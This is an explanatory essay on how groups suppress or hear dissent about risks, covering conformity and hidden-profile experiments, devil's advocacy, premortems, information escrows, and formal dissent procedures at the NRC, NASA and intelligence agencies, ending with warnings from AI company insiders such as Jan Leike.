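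In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed small groups of students a line and asked each of them to say aloud which of three other lines matched it in length. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but the 123 subjects went along with the group in about 37 per cent of those rounds. About a quarter of them never did.

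Asch then told one of his helpers to answer correctly, and subjects gave in only about a quarter as often. Even when the helper chose a line that was further off than the majority's, subjects made mistakes only 9 per cent of the time. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one challenger frees the others to speak.

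Subjects who could write their answers down in private also made far fewer mistakes, which suggests that many of those who conformed aloud knew the right answer. In a risk review, nobody can see the right answer, so a reviewer who hears nine colleagues say 1 per cent has some reason to think they know better, and may drop a private estimate of 10 per cent in good faith. The group then loses what that reviewer knew, just as it would if the reviewer had kept quiet out of fear. Asch's subjects also had no careers at stake, so his figures are not a reliable guide to how often employees give in.

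### Facts that only one person knows

A group can miss a danger even when all its members are willing to speak. Suppose three reviewers have all seen the same three reassuring test results for a product, and each has also seen two worrying results that the others have not. Each reviewer knows three reasons to approve the product and two to reject it, but together they know three reasons to approve it and six to reject it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know separately. The numbers come from an example about job candidates in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

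Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. In it, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when each member had just part of it. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts.

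Doubts go unspoken partly because a fact that few people know is less likely to come up in discussion. If each member of a ten-person panel has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all ten know is almost certain to come up, while a fact that only one knows has a 40 per cent chance. People also repeat shared facts more often, and they mostly bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Even if members share everything they know, the group may still fail, because people judge new facts in the light of the opinion they arrived with. Some experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone.

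Experienced decision makers do no better than students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, had 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations choose a manager from three candidates in a hidden-profile task. They worked in 47 groups of three. Eight board members who saw the full information beforehand all picked the same candidate, but only a fifth of the groups chose that candidate. The groups usually chose the candidate most of their members had preferred before the discussion. The board members were still satisfied with how they had decided, so they had no reason to look for what they had missed.

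### Futility and the meaning of silence

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about raising concerns with their bosses. All but six remembered keeping an important concern to themselves, and only around half said they were usually at ease raising one. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them and that valued relationships would suffer. The third most common reason was a belief that speaking up would make no difference. Boisjoly and Thompson similarly stopped arguing when they saw that nobody was listening.

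The interviewees came from part-time business classes at one university. Someone who has kept quiet once may also usually speak up. Morrison and two other colleagues later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys of employees, which linked silence to feeling powerless. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this feeling had much less effect when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

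If people withhold doubts, their silence is poor evidence of safety. Take the well-placed person from the earlier example, who suspects a danger in 60 per cent of the cases where it is real and in 5 per cent of those where it isn't. The base rate is 2 per cent, and ten such people, whose errors are independent, all say nothing:

| Share of doubters who speak up | Probability of danger when all ten are silent |
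|---|---|
| All | About 1 in 280,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 1,350 |
| One in ten | 1.1% |

Real colleagues make some of the same mistakes, so silence from even a very frank staff would be less reassuring than the first row suggests. In the last row, the risk is still more than half what it was before ten people stayed silent.

### Blame for warnings that come to nothing

When someone warns of a 5 per cent risk, the harm will probably never happen. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that the prospect of raising a false alarm makes people reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large harms. They expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's money.

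In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a new virus emerging within three years and killing millions. A $10 billion vaccine would prevent all the harm. Even if only a million people would otherwise die, the vaccine would cost $200,000 for each life it could be expected to save, far less than American government agencies usually consider worth paying. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average willingness to warn was moderately higher if they could stay anonymous (5.25) than if the public would know their names (4.56). Anonymity made a larger difference to their concern about blame, which averaged 2.90 when they were anonymous and 4.12 when they were named.

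Another study varied the probability of a disaster while keeping the expected number of deaths almost the same. Its 539 American participants imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing 1 million. Those warning of the unlikely storm feared blame more (4.39 against 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms. Elected local officials in the United States, asked about a loss of public revenue, also preferred anonymity more strongly when the loss was unlikely but large.

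Caviola and colleagues put a similar choice to 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers considered two dangers from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely and severe, the other likely and moderate. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely danger and 2.96 for the likely one. This is good evidence that experts share the fear, but the study did not measure whether any of them had kept quiet.

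The philosopher Huw Price adds a second reason for experts to fear for their reputations. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argues that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel and hard to study, so a scientist who names one has to speculate. Colleagues may then disapprove of the unconventional views as well as the gloomy forecast. People who worry about AI are also accused of having raised false alarms about earlier models. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that they make matters worse when they rush to deny it, because they seem to accept that even one false alarm would be shameful.

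People were more reluctant to warn when nobody else had and when they lacked objective evidence of the danger. An insider with one odd test result may face both obstacles. People became much more willing once others had warned, and in a simulation the first few warnings could set off a cascade. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two of the company's research leads posted in support, though they might have spoken anyway. Warnings prompted by earlier ones provide less independent evidence.

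The fear of blame is realistic. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified if the danger did not materialise, even though the warner could not have known that it wouldn't. But people blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warning had included the probability of the danger. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were also more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that gave a probability.

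### Authentic dissenters and devil's advocates

A manager who suspects that a group agrees too easily can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as authentic dissent, in which the person disagreeing believes what they say. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one member disagreed with the participant, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view instead of considering new possibilities.

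Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one condition participants knew that the advocate held the assigned view, in another they knew that the advocate did not, and in the third they did not know what the advocate believed. Participants produced more and better solutions with the authentic dissenter than with any of the three advocates. An objection may therefore lose some of its force when a chair assigns someone to make it, even if that person believes it. Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

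More ideas do not guarantee a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, measured correctness directly. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three had four good points and six bad. Each student saw only part of this, and to most of them the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The researchers asked for everyone's private preference and then put the groups together:

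| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Dissenters seem to have helped even when they were wrong, though they made the most difference when they were right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start named its favourite candidate and stopped without mentioning any facts.

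The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is the less certain result. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 7 and 26 per cent about 4 per cent of the time, and Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985. The researchers also told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others did not, assurances that nobody can give a release panel. The experiment did not include devil's advocates, so it cannot show how many more groups would have chosen the best candidate with an assigned critic.

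Other research on assigned dissent is mixed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found it improved group decisions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups that compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate examined their assumptions better but took longer to produce a plan. Coffeng and colleagues had some of the board members in their study each argue for an assigned candidate and others list pros and cons. Neither procedure improved the choice, though both made people feel that they had weighed the arguments properly. Only 23 groups used a procedure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a false sense of thoroughness is a real drawback.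 A chair should therefore look for somebody who really disagrees before assigning somebody the role.

### Premortems and private estimates

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to make criticism easier. Before a decision is final, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason is listed. Because finding faults is the task, a person who finds one looks helpful rather than disloyal. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends a routine ten-minute version.

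Research on premortems has looked at how many reasons for failure people think of and how far their confidence in a plan falls, but it has not shown that organisations that hold premortems suffer fewer disasters. A team will list reasons for failure even if the project is sound, so a long list is not evidence of danger. A premortem is useful when it produces a specific concern that somebody can check, such as a test that nobody ran.

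Asking people to write down a probability privately, before they hear anyone else's, deals more directly with the pressure to conform that Asch found. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a coordinator circulates the anonymous estimates and the reasons for them, and people revise their own over several rounds. The experiments by Asch and by Caviola and colleagues suggest that people are franker in private, but they didn't measure whether organisations make safer decisions as a result.

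Collecting estimates can also discourage discussion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that groups often bargain over their members' preferences instead of discussing the information. If a chair opens by announcing that nine of ten people estimated 1 per cent, the panel may see nothing left to discuss. Collecting reasons along with the estimates, and discussing the reasons first, is safer.

### Information escrows

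An information escrow is meant for people who would complain if they knew they were not alone. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes it mainly as a way to report sexual harassment. A victim gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of other people have complained about the same person. The intermediary then sends all the complaints to the authorities together. People who deposit a complaint don't know whether theirs is the first.

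A second advantage of this secrecy is that it makes matching details much stronger evidence. Once an accusation is public, later accusers may copy its details. People who deposit complaints without knowing of each other's can't do that unless they have talked elsewhere. The same would apply to two engineers who separately reported the same fault.

Ayres and Unkovic made their case by argument, because nobody had yet put such a system into practice. An escrow is of little use if the second deposit rarely comes, and the related escrows they found had very different results. In 2004, Yale students secretly named fellow students they would like to date, and the system revealed only mutual interest. It matched 856 couples from 5,143 entries. Nebraska let people in lawsuits deposit secret settlement offers, but the 252 offers deposited settled only one case.

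An escrow that holds a complaint until a second one matches it will never release a warning if only one employee has seen the alarming test. If three people share the doubt and each has an even chance of depositing it, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one does, but only a 50 per cent chance that at least two do. The intermediary also has to recognise that the complaints match, which is easier when two people name the same harasser than when they describe the same technical danger in different words.

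Ayres and Unkovic concluded that escrows are most useful when several people are likely to know of the wrongdoing and too few report it. They wanted depositors to keep the right to complain directly at any time. A company that used an escrow for safety concerns could tell depositors a week before each release if their reports were still unmatched, so that they could decide whether to raise the concern alone.

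### What anonymity costs

Caviola and colleagues told participants in their virus study that decision makers would take the warning seriously whether or not it was anonymous. Real recipients may take an anonymous warning less seriously, and they have some reason to. They cannot ask an unknown author what the test showed, whether the author ran it or heard about it, or what would change the author's mind. They also cannot tell whether five anonymous notes came from five people or one.

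A warning can lose most of its value as evidence when the recipient does not know who sent it. On the earlier figures, a warning from the well-placed person has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability of danger from 2 to 20 per cent. Now suppose that the warning is anonymous and equally likely to have come from this person or from a colleague who warns in 30 per cent of cases whether or not there is danger. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.6, and the probability rises only to 5 per cent. The sender's identity matters much less if the warning includes a test result that the recipient can reproduce.

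An intermediary who knows the author of an anonymous doubt can make up for some of what anonymity loses, by confirming that the person had access to the evidence and by relaying questions and answers. Even then, the rest of the group may treat the doubt as they would a devil's advocate's argument. *Conviction by proxy* argues that they should not, because somebody really believes an anonymous objection. That is plausible but untested. In a small team, colleagues may be able to guess who raised the doubt anyway, since only one or two people could have known about the result.

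### A release review for ten people

A panel deciding whether to approve a new system can combine several of these methods in one meeting. It needs a precise question, such as how likely a serious accident is within six months of release, and a facilitator with no stake in the launch date.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | The day before, each member sends the facilitator a probability, the reasons for it and any fact that others may not know | People are franker in private, but nobody in these studies tested the effect on release decisions |
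| Reasons from the extremes | The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain them before anyone sees the full set of numbers | Authentic dissent improves decisions, but the speaking order is untested |
| Discussion | The panel lists the relevant facts and checks those that only one member knew | Groups that share more information perform better, but procedures meant to make them do so often fail |
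| Private re-estimate | Each member sends a new probability | Indirect, from the experiments on conformity |
| Recorded minority view | Anyone who still disagrees writes down why, and the decision maker replies | None from these experiments |

The evidence for sharing information comes largely from Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, which combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that sharing predicted performance in every kind of group it compared. Some of that link may exist because good teams both share more and perform better.

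In the earlier example, nine reviewers said 1 per cent and the insider said 30. Suppose the insider said 30 because a safety cut-off failed in 3 of 200 test runs with one configuration, and nobody had put this in the summary. Another member has written that most customers will use this configuration, and a third member that the monitoring team cannot observe it. Neither had thought their own point important, because neither knew about the failed runs. The panel also learns that a faulty test rig caused one of the three failures.

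In the second round, the insider lowers their estimate to 20 per cent. Two members say 8 per cent, three say 5 and four stay at 1. The median has risen from 1 to 5 per cent, the plain average from 3.9 to 5.5 and the geometric mean of odds from 1.4 to 3.4. All three results are now above the 2.5 per cent threshold for a delay, whereas before the meeting the decision depended on which formula the analyst used. If the rig had caused all three failures, the insider might have dropped to 2 per cent, and the panel could have launched for a better reason than a majority vote.

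If a member wants to remain unnamed, the facilitator can read out that person's reasons and carry questions back during a break, though some detail is lost this way. The manager responsible for the release should speak after the others, or stay out of the room until the second round. This advice follows from Asch's findings about majorities and Milliken and colleagues' findings about bosses, though neither study tested it.

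A recorded minority view informs people who were not in the meeting. Nuclear regulators and space agencies have formal dissent procedures for the same purpose. Aldrich and Moore would have learned of the engineers' objection if it had been recorded on a page in the Challenger launch papers. Such a page should include the dissenter's probability, the evidence and an observation that would change the dissenter's mind, such as 1,000 further test runs without a failure. Someone can then carry out those runs, and score the estimate once the six months it covers are over.

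## How do formal dissent procedures work in nuclear regulation, spaceflight and intelligence?

A recorded minority view helps only if someone has to read and answer it. In a formal dissent procedure, an organisation records a disagreement in writing, reviews it and gives a reasoned reply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and regulates civilian reactors, has two such procedures. NASA has one, and the US intelligence agencies include dissents in their joint estimates.

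| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion (DPO) | NASA formal dissent | US intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Staff who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft | Almost any employee or contractor | Members of a project team | An agency, or occasionally a senior officer |
| Who reviews | A coordinator | A panel, usually of three | The next level of management | The other agencies |
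| Target time | 11–15 working days | 11–21 working days | None fixed | The estimate's own deadline |
| Does work wait? | Normally | No | Normally, but a manager may go ahead at risk | No |
| Who decides | The manager above the person signing the document | The head of the office that took the position | Successive levels, up to the NASA administrator | Each agency keeps its own view |
| What the public sees | The form, if the filer asks and managers agree | The file, on the same terms | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, unless officials declassify the estimate |

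The NRC's time targets date from March 2026. The other entries for the NRC follow its directives of 2020 and 2023.

### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign to show they agree. Under the rules in NRC (2020), an employee who disagrees normally has to talk to managers first. If that fails, the employee writes down the objection, its likely effect on the agency's work and an alternative. The employee and a coordinator agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator drafts a written reply if the employee wants one. The whole file then goes back to everyone on the sign-off list, and those who had already signed may withdraw their agreement. One visible objection can make others more willing to speak up, as in Asch's experiments. Except in rare circumstances, the document cannot go out until the manager above its signatory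 has approved the result.

After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a position, an employee or contractor can dispute it by filing a differing professional opinion (DPO). Under NRC (2023), the filer can suggest members for the review panel, which should normally include one of the people suggested. The chair normally comes from another office, and the panel is not supposed to consider the filer's motives or qualifications. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous DPOs, but a manager can file one on an employee's behalf and relay questions and answers.

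The panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides, and has to explain the decision in enough detail for an outsider to follow. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

Until 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aimed to decide a differing professional opinion (DPO) within 135 working days, about 27 weeks, and an appeal within another 77. The rules do not suspend the disputed position in the meantime, although managers are supposed to act if the danger looks immediate. After an emergency diesel generator failed at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona in 2016, the NRC let the reactor run without it for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. Troy Pruett, an NRC manager, filed a DPO. A review that began with the 62-day permission and took the full 135 working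 days would have ended about four months after the permission ran out.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that one of Pruett's candidates joined the panel, managers chose the other three members, and a majority sided with management. The group thinks the selection guaranteed the result, but the majority may simply have thought management was right. The panel still suggested clearer guidance for two-part applications like this one.

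### What happened to people who filed

Few people use either procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, of which 24 had been decided and one had been withdrawn. It did not report how many of the 24 filers had won. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, seven said the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey excluded filers who had left the agency, and they may have had the worst experiences.

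People who filed non-concurrences gave a much bleaker account that same year. About three quarters of those surveyed reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63 per cent felt colleagues had excluded them from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). A quarter thought they had missed a promotion because they objected. Only 32 per cent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, substantiated several complaints about performance reviews. A non-concurrence holds up a document that the filer's own managers are trying to issue, which may explain some of the difference.

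In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* had already found slow decisions and a strong belief among staff that filing harmed careers. An internal study released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) concluded that fear of reprisal might keep employees quiet, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum (2018) reported in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of DPO filers described negative consequences. There may have been only a handful of respondents. The NRC surveyed so few filers that it withheld the figures from the released study in case readers could identify them.

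Even mistaken fear matters if it stops people from filing objections. Harrison (2018), who led the NRC's own review of the two procedures, pointed out in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that a sound objection improves a decision only if somebody files it and the reviewers then reach the right answer. If half of all sound objections are filed and reviewers get half of those right, three quarters fail to improve the decision. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures. He also found wide agreement among the people he interviewed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to keep them, but giving staff a hearing does not necessarily improve safety.

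### The faster procedure of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC sharply cut its time targets. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the agency's executive director, said that it had been slow and that many of the disputes had little bearing on safety. Non-concurrences had taken 59 working days, while two trials of the new process averaged 7.5. Staff now rank each case by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on nothing else until they have finished. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, had urged the NRC to match its response to the safety significance of each dispute.

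A faster review can make a DPO more useful, because the disputed position stays in force during the review. A decision on Palo Verde within 21 working days could have come before half of the 62 days had passed. Ranking warnings by significance is riskier, because dissenters and their managers often disagree about how significant a danger is. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy thought the O-ring question was settled. An agency that ranks a warning as minor and then gives it little attention may never find out that the ranking was wrong. Two trials, both on non-concurrences, are too few to show whether faster reviews miss more.

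An objection can also go through the whole procedure without changing the outcome. NRC staff considered a non-concurrence while preparing new criteria for which faults found at reactors count as more than minor. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' approval of the revised criteria on 25 March. A good procedure will reject weak objections, so this outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad.

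### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle. About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that the foam had breached the front edge of the wing, letting in hot gas.

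Engineers who analysed the strike during the flight wanted the military to photograph the wing. The board counted three requests, none of which produced a picture. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images, and the effort to obtain them stopped. Rodney Rocha, one of the leading engineers on the analysis, called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" in an email that he showed to a colleague but did not send. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

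Without pictures, the engineers had to prove that the wing was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described after Challenger. The engineers' analysis contained large uncertainties, but the mission managers heard a short summary that found no threat to the flight. NASA later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if the agency had learned of serious damage early enough.

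The board recommended an independent technical authority, with control over safety requirements and any exceptions to them, and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA reorganised this more than once. Today its engineering, safety and medical specialists have a line of authority separate from that of the project managers. A team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the administrator. A project manager who goes ahead in the meantime must tell the next level of both lines of authority.

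NASA's rules therefore address two of the failures before the Challenger accident: senior managers never heard of the objection, and the people who overruled it were responsible for the schedule. It is harder to judge how well the rules work, because NASA measured its dissent procedure only through questions in safety surveys, according to Harrison's comparison of such procedures. Without data on how many dissents were filed and upheld, or on what happened to the people who filed them, the evidence comes from individual cases.

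In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their objections before overruling them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but that does not show who was right about the foam.

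In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without the two astronauts it had taken there. Some of its thrusters had failed on the way. Boeing believed that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA's engineers could not rule out further failures, and this time the agency did not require proof that the thrusters would fail. The empty capsule landed without trouble.

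### Dissents in intelligence estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council drafts it, analysts from the agencies argue over the text, and the heads of the agencies approve it. An agency that still disagrees can have its own view printed in the estimate, as the State Department did on Iraq in 2002. Officials used to call this "taking a footnote". An individual analyst usually has to persuade their own agency first, so the procedure does little for an analyst whose superiors agree with the consensus.

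Congress strengthened the system in 2004, after the Iraq failure. A new law required the director of national intelligence to have a process for alternative analysis, which tests other explanations of the same evidence, and to give analysts someone to consult about bias or political pressure. An ombudsman now fills that role. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate's intelligence committee that analysts had applied inconsistent standards to Russian and Chinese activity around the 2020 election. That March, officials published an assessment that China had not tried to change the result. They printed alongside it the contrary view of one senior officer, the national intelligence officer for cyber, with his reasons and degree of confidence.

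A printed dissent gives the reader more information than a median would, because it shows where the agencies disagree and how strongly. But a president can act on the majority view without answering the minority, and nobody has to check later who was right. Most estimates stay classified, so outsiders cannot count the dissents or work out what share proved correct.

The procedure also does not protect analysts from the people they advise. In April 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. This judgement undercut the Trump administration's stated grounds for deporting Venezuelans. The council's assessment also recorded a partial disagreement by the FBI. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said that the two had politicised intelligence, while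 critics said they were being punished for an unwelcome finding.

### Israel's contrarian unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel. In the days before the war, a young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, had written two memoranda arguing that an Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on. After an official inquiry by the Agranat Commission, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own prevailing assessments. The department is often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". It could send its papers straight to the head of military intelligence and to political leaders.

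Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli media have reported that the head of the contrarian department warned in the preceding weeks that the assessment of Hamas might be wrong. If so, the warnings did not change the assessment. The army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had expected a raid to cross the border at eight places at most, but Hamas used more than 60 routes.

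Other warnings came from people whose job was to watch Gaza, and were based on evidence. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, wrote that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the work but thought the scenario imaginary. The analyst disagreed, and a colleague reminded the colonel of 1973. Young women soldiers who monitored the border cameras said afterwards that they had reported unusual activity but nobody had taken them seriously.

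Readers had good reason to give the two kinds of warning different weight. Suppose a contrarian unit argues against the accepted view in 90 per cent of cases where a danger is real and 80 per cent where it is not. Its disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and would raise a 2 per cent probability of attack only to 2.2 per cent. If the exercise was five times as likely with an attack in preparation as without one, it would have raised the same probability to about 9 per cent. The experiments on devil's advocates found a similar weakness in assigned dissent. A contrarian unit adds much more when it finds an overlooked report and makes somebody explain it.

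The unit's existence may even have made it easier to dismiss the analyst, since people in the organisation could believe that somebody was already challenging its assumptions, but this is a guess. Hindsight also makes the analyst's message stand out from the others officers received in those months. False alarms had been expensive for Israel, which partially mobilised in the spring of 1973 for a war that did not come until the autumn. But the July warning named a document and an exercise that officers could compare line by line. The officer who received it could reject it on his own, with no outside reviewer and no duty to say what would change his mind.

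### Reports and lawsuits at US companies

The nuclear, space and intelligence agencies handle too few formal dissents to show whether encouraging people to speak up prevents harm. Companies have far more data, although most of it concerns ordinary misconduct. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) covers more than a million reports that employees of over 900 US public companies made through internal hotlines and websites. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems.

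Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In an article on the research, the two accounting scholars said that a one-standard-deviation rise in use of the reporting system was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent less paid in settlements over three years. This is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, because if reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more of them should have faced more lawsuits.

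Stubben and Welch's study is weaker evidence that extra reports prevent lawsuits. Honest managers may both encourage staff to speak and avoid breaking the law, so lawsuits might have been rare even without the reports. Stubben and Welch could adjust for differences such as company size, but nobody assigned the reporting systems at random, and all the companies had chosen to pay for one. A complaint about a bullying supervisor or a false expense claim is also much easier to verify than a warning of an accident that has never happened. Harrison made a related point about the NRC, where filings can rise because staff trust the procedure more or because decisions have got worse, so the number alone is hard to interpret.

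### What a dissent needs in order to change a decision

No study has compared these procedures on the same kind of decision, so the argument for any one feature rests on what went wrong where it was missing. The procedures differ most clearly in whether dissent delays the decision. A non-concurrence normally holds up the document, and a formal dissent at NASA normally holds up the project. A differing professional opinion (DPO) or a dissent in an intelligence estimate leaves the disputed position in force, so a correct objection may be accepted only after the harm is done.

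The person who rules on the objection should also not be responsible for the schedule or for the disputed position. NASA's technical authority comes closest to this. The NRC gives a differing professional opinion a fairly independent panel, but the head of the office concerned can overrule it. Nobody rules on dissents to an intelligence estimate, and the Israeli analyst's warning went only to the officer whose assessment it contradicted.

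A reviewer who can order a test or an inspection can sometimes settle the question, while one who can only read both sides' arguments may end up choosing the more confident writer. Rocha, for example, needed a photograph more than a hearing. An NRC panel can search records, interview people and bring in outside experts, but a dissenting footnote in an intelligence estimate gives no one those powers.

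Protection from retaliation is the feature that dissent procedures promise most often, but it is also the one least often shown to work. The NRC forbids reprisal and tells managers not to mark people down in appraisals for filing a dissent. In its own surveys, though, many filers said they believed they had suffered for it. An organisation could check for retaliation by comparing the later reviews and promotions of filers, including those who have left, with those of similar colleagues.

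The usual objection to making decisions wait, that anyone could then block anything, seems exaggerated for an organisation like the NRC. It makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten formal dissents or fewer. Even if all ten were non-concurrences and each held up a document for the full 15 working days, the total delay would be 150 working days, spread over ten documents. A three-week delay would matter more to a company about to release a product ahead of a rival, and its staff might object more often. The company could still limit the wait to disputes about severe harm and set a deadline for the reply.

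## What have AI company insiders warned of, and what followed?

The best-known warnings from AI company insiders reached the public through resignation posts, open letters and interviews. No formal procedure required a reasoned reply, so the companies answered when and how they chose. Outsiders can check some of these warnings much more fully than others.

### Leike and the promised computing power

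In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company publicly pledged to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever did. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

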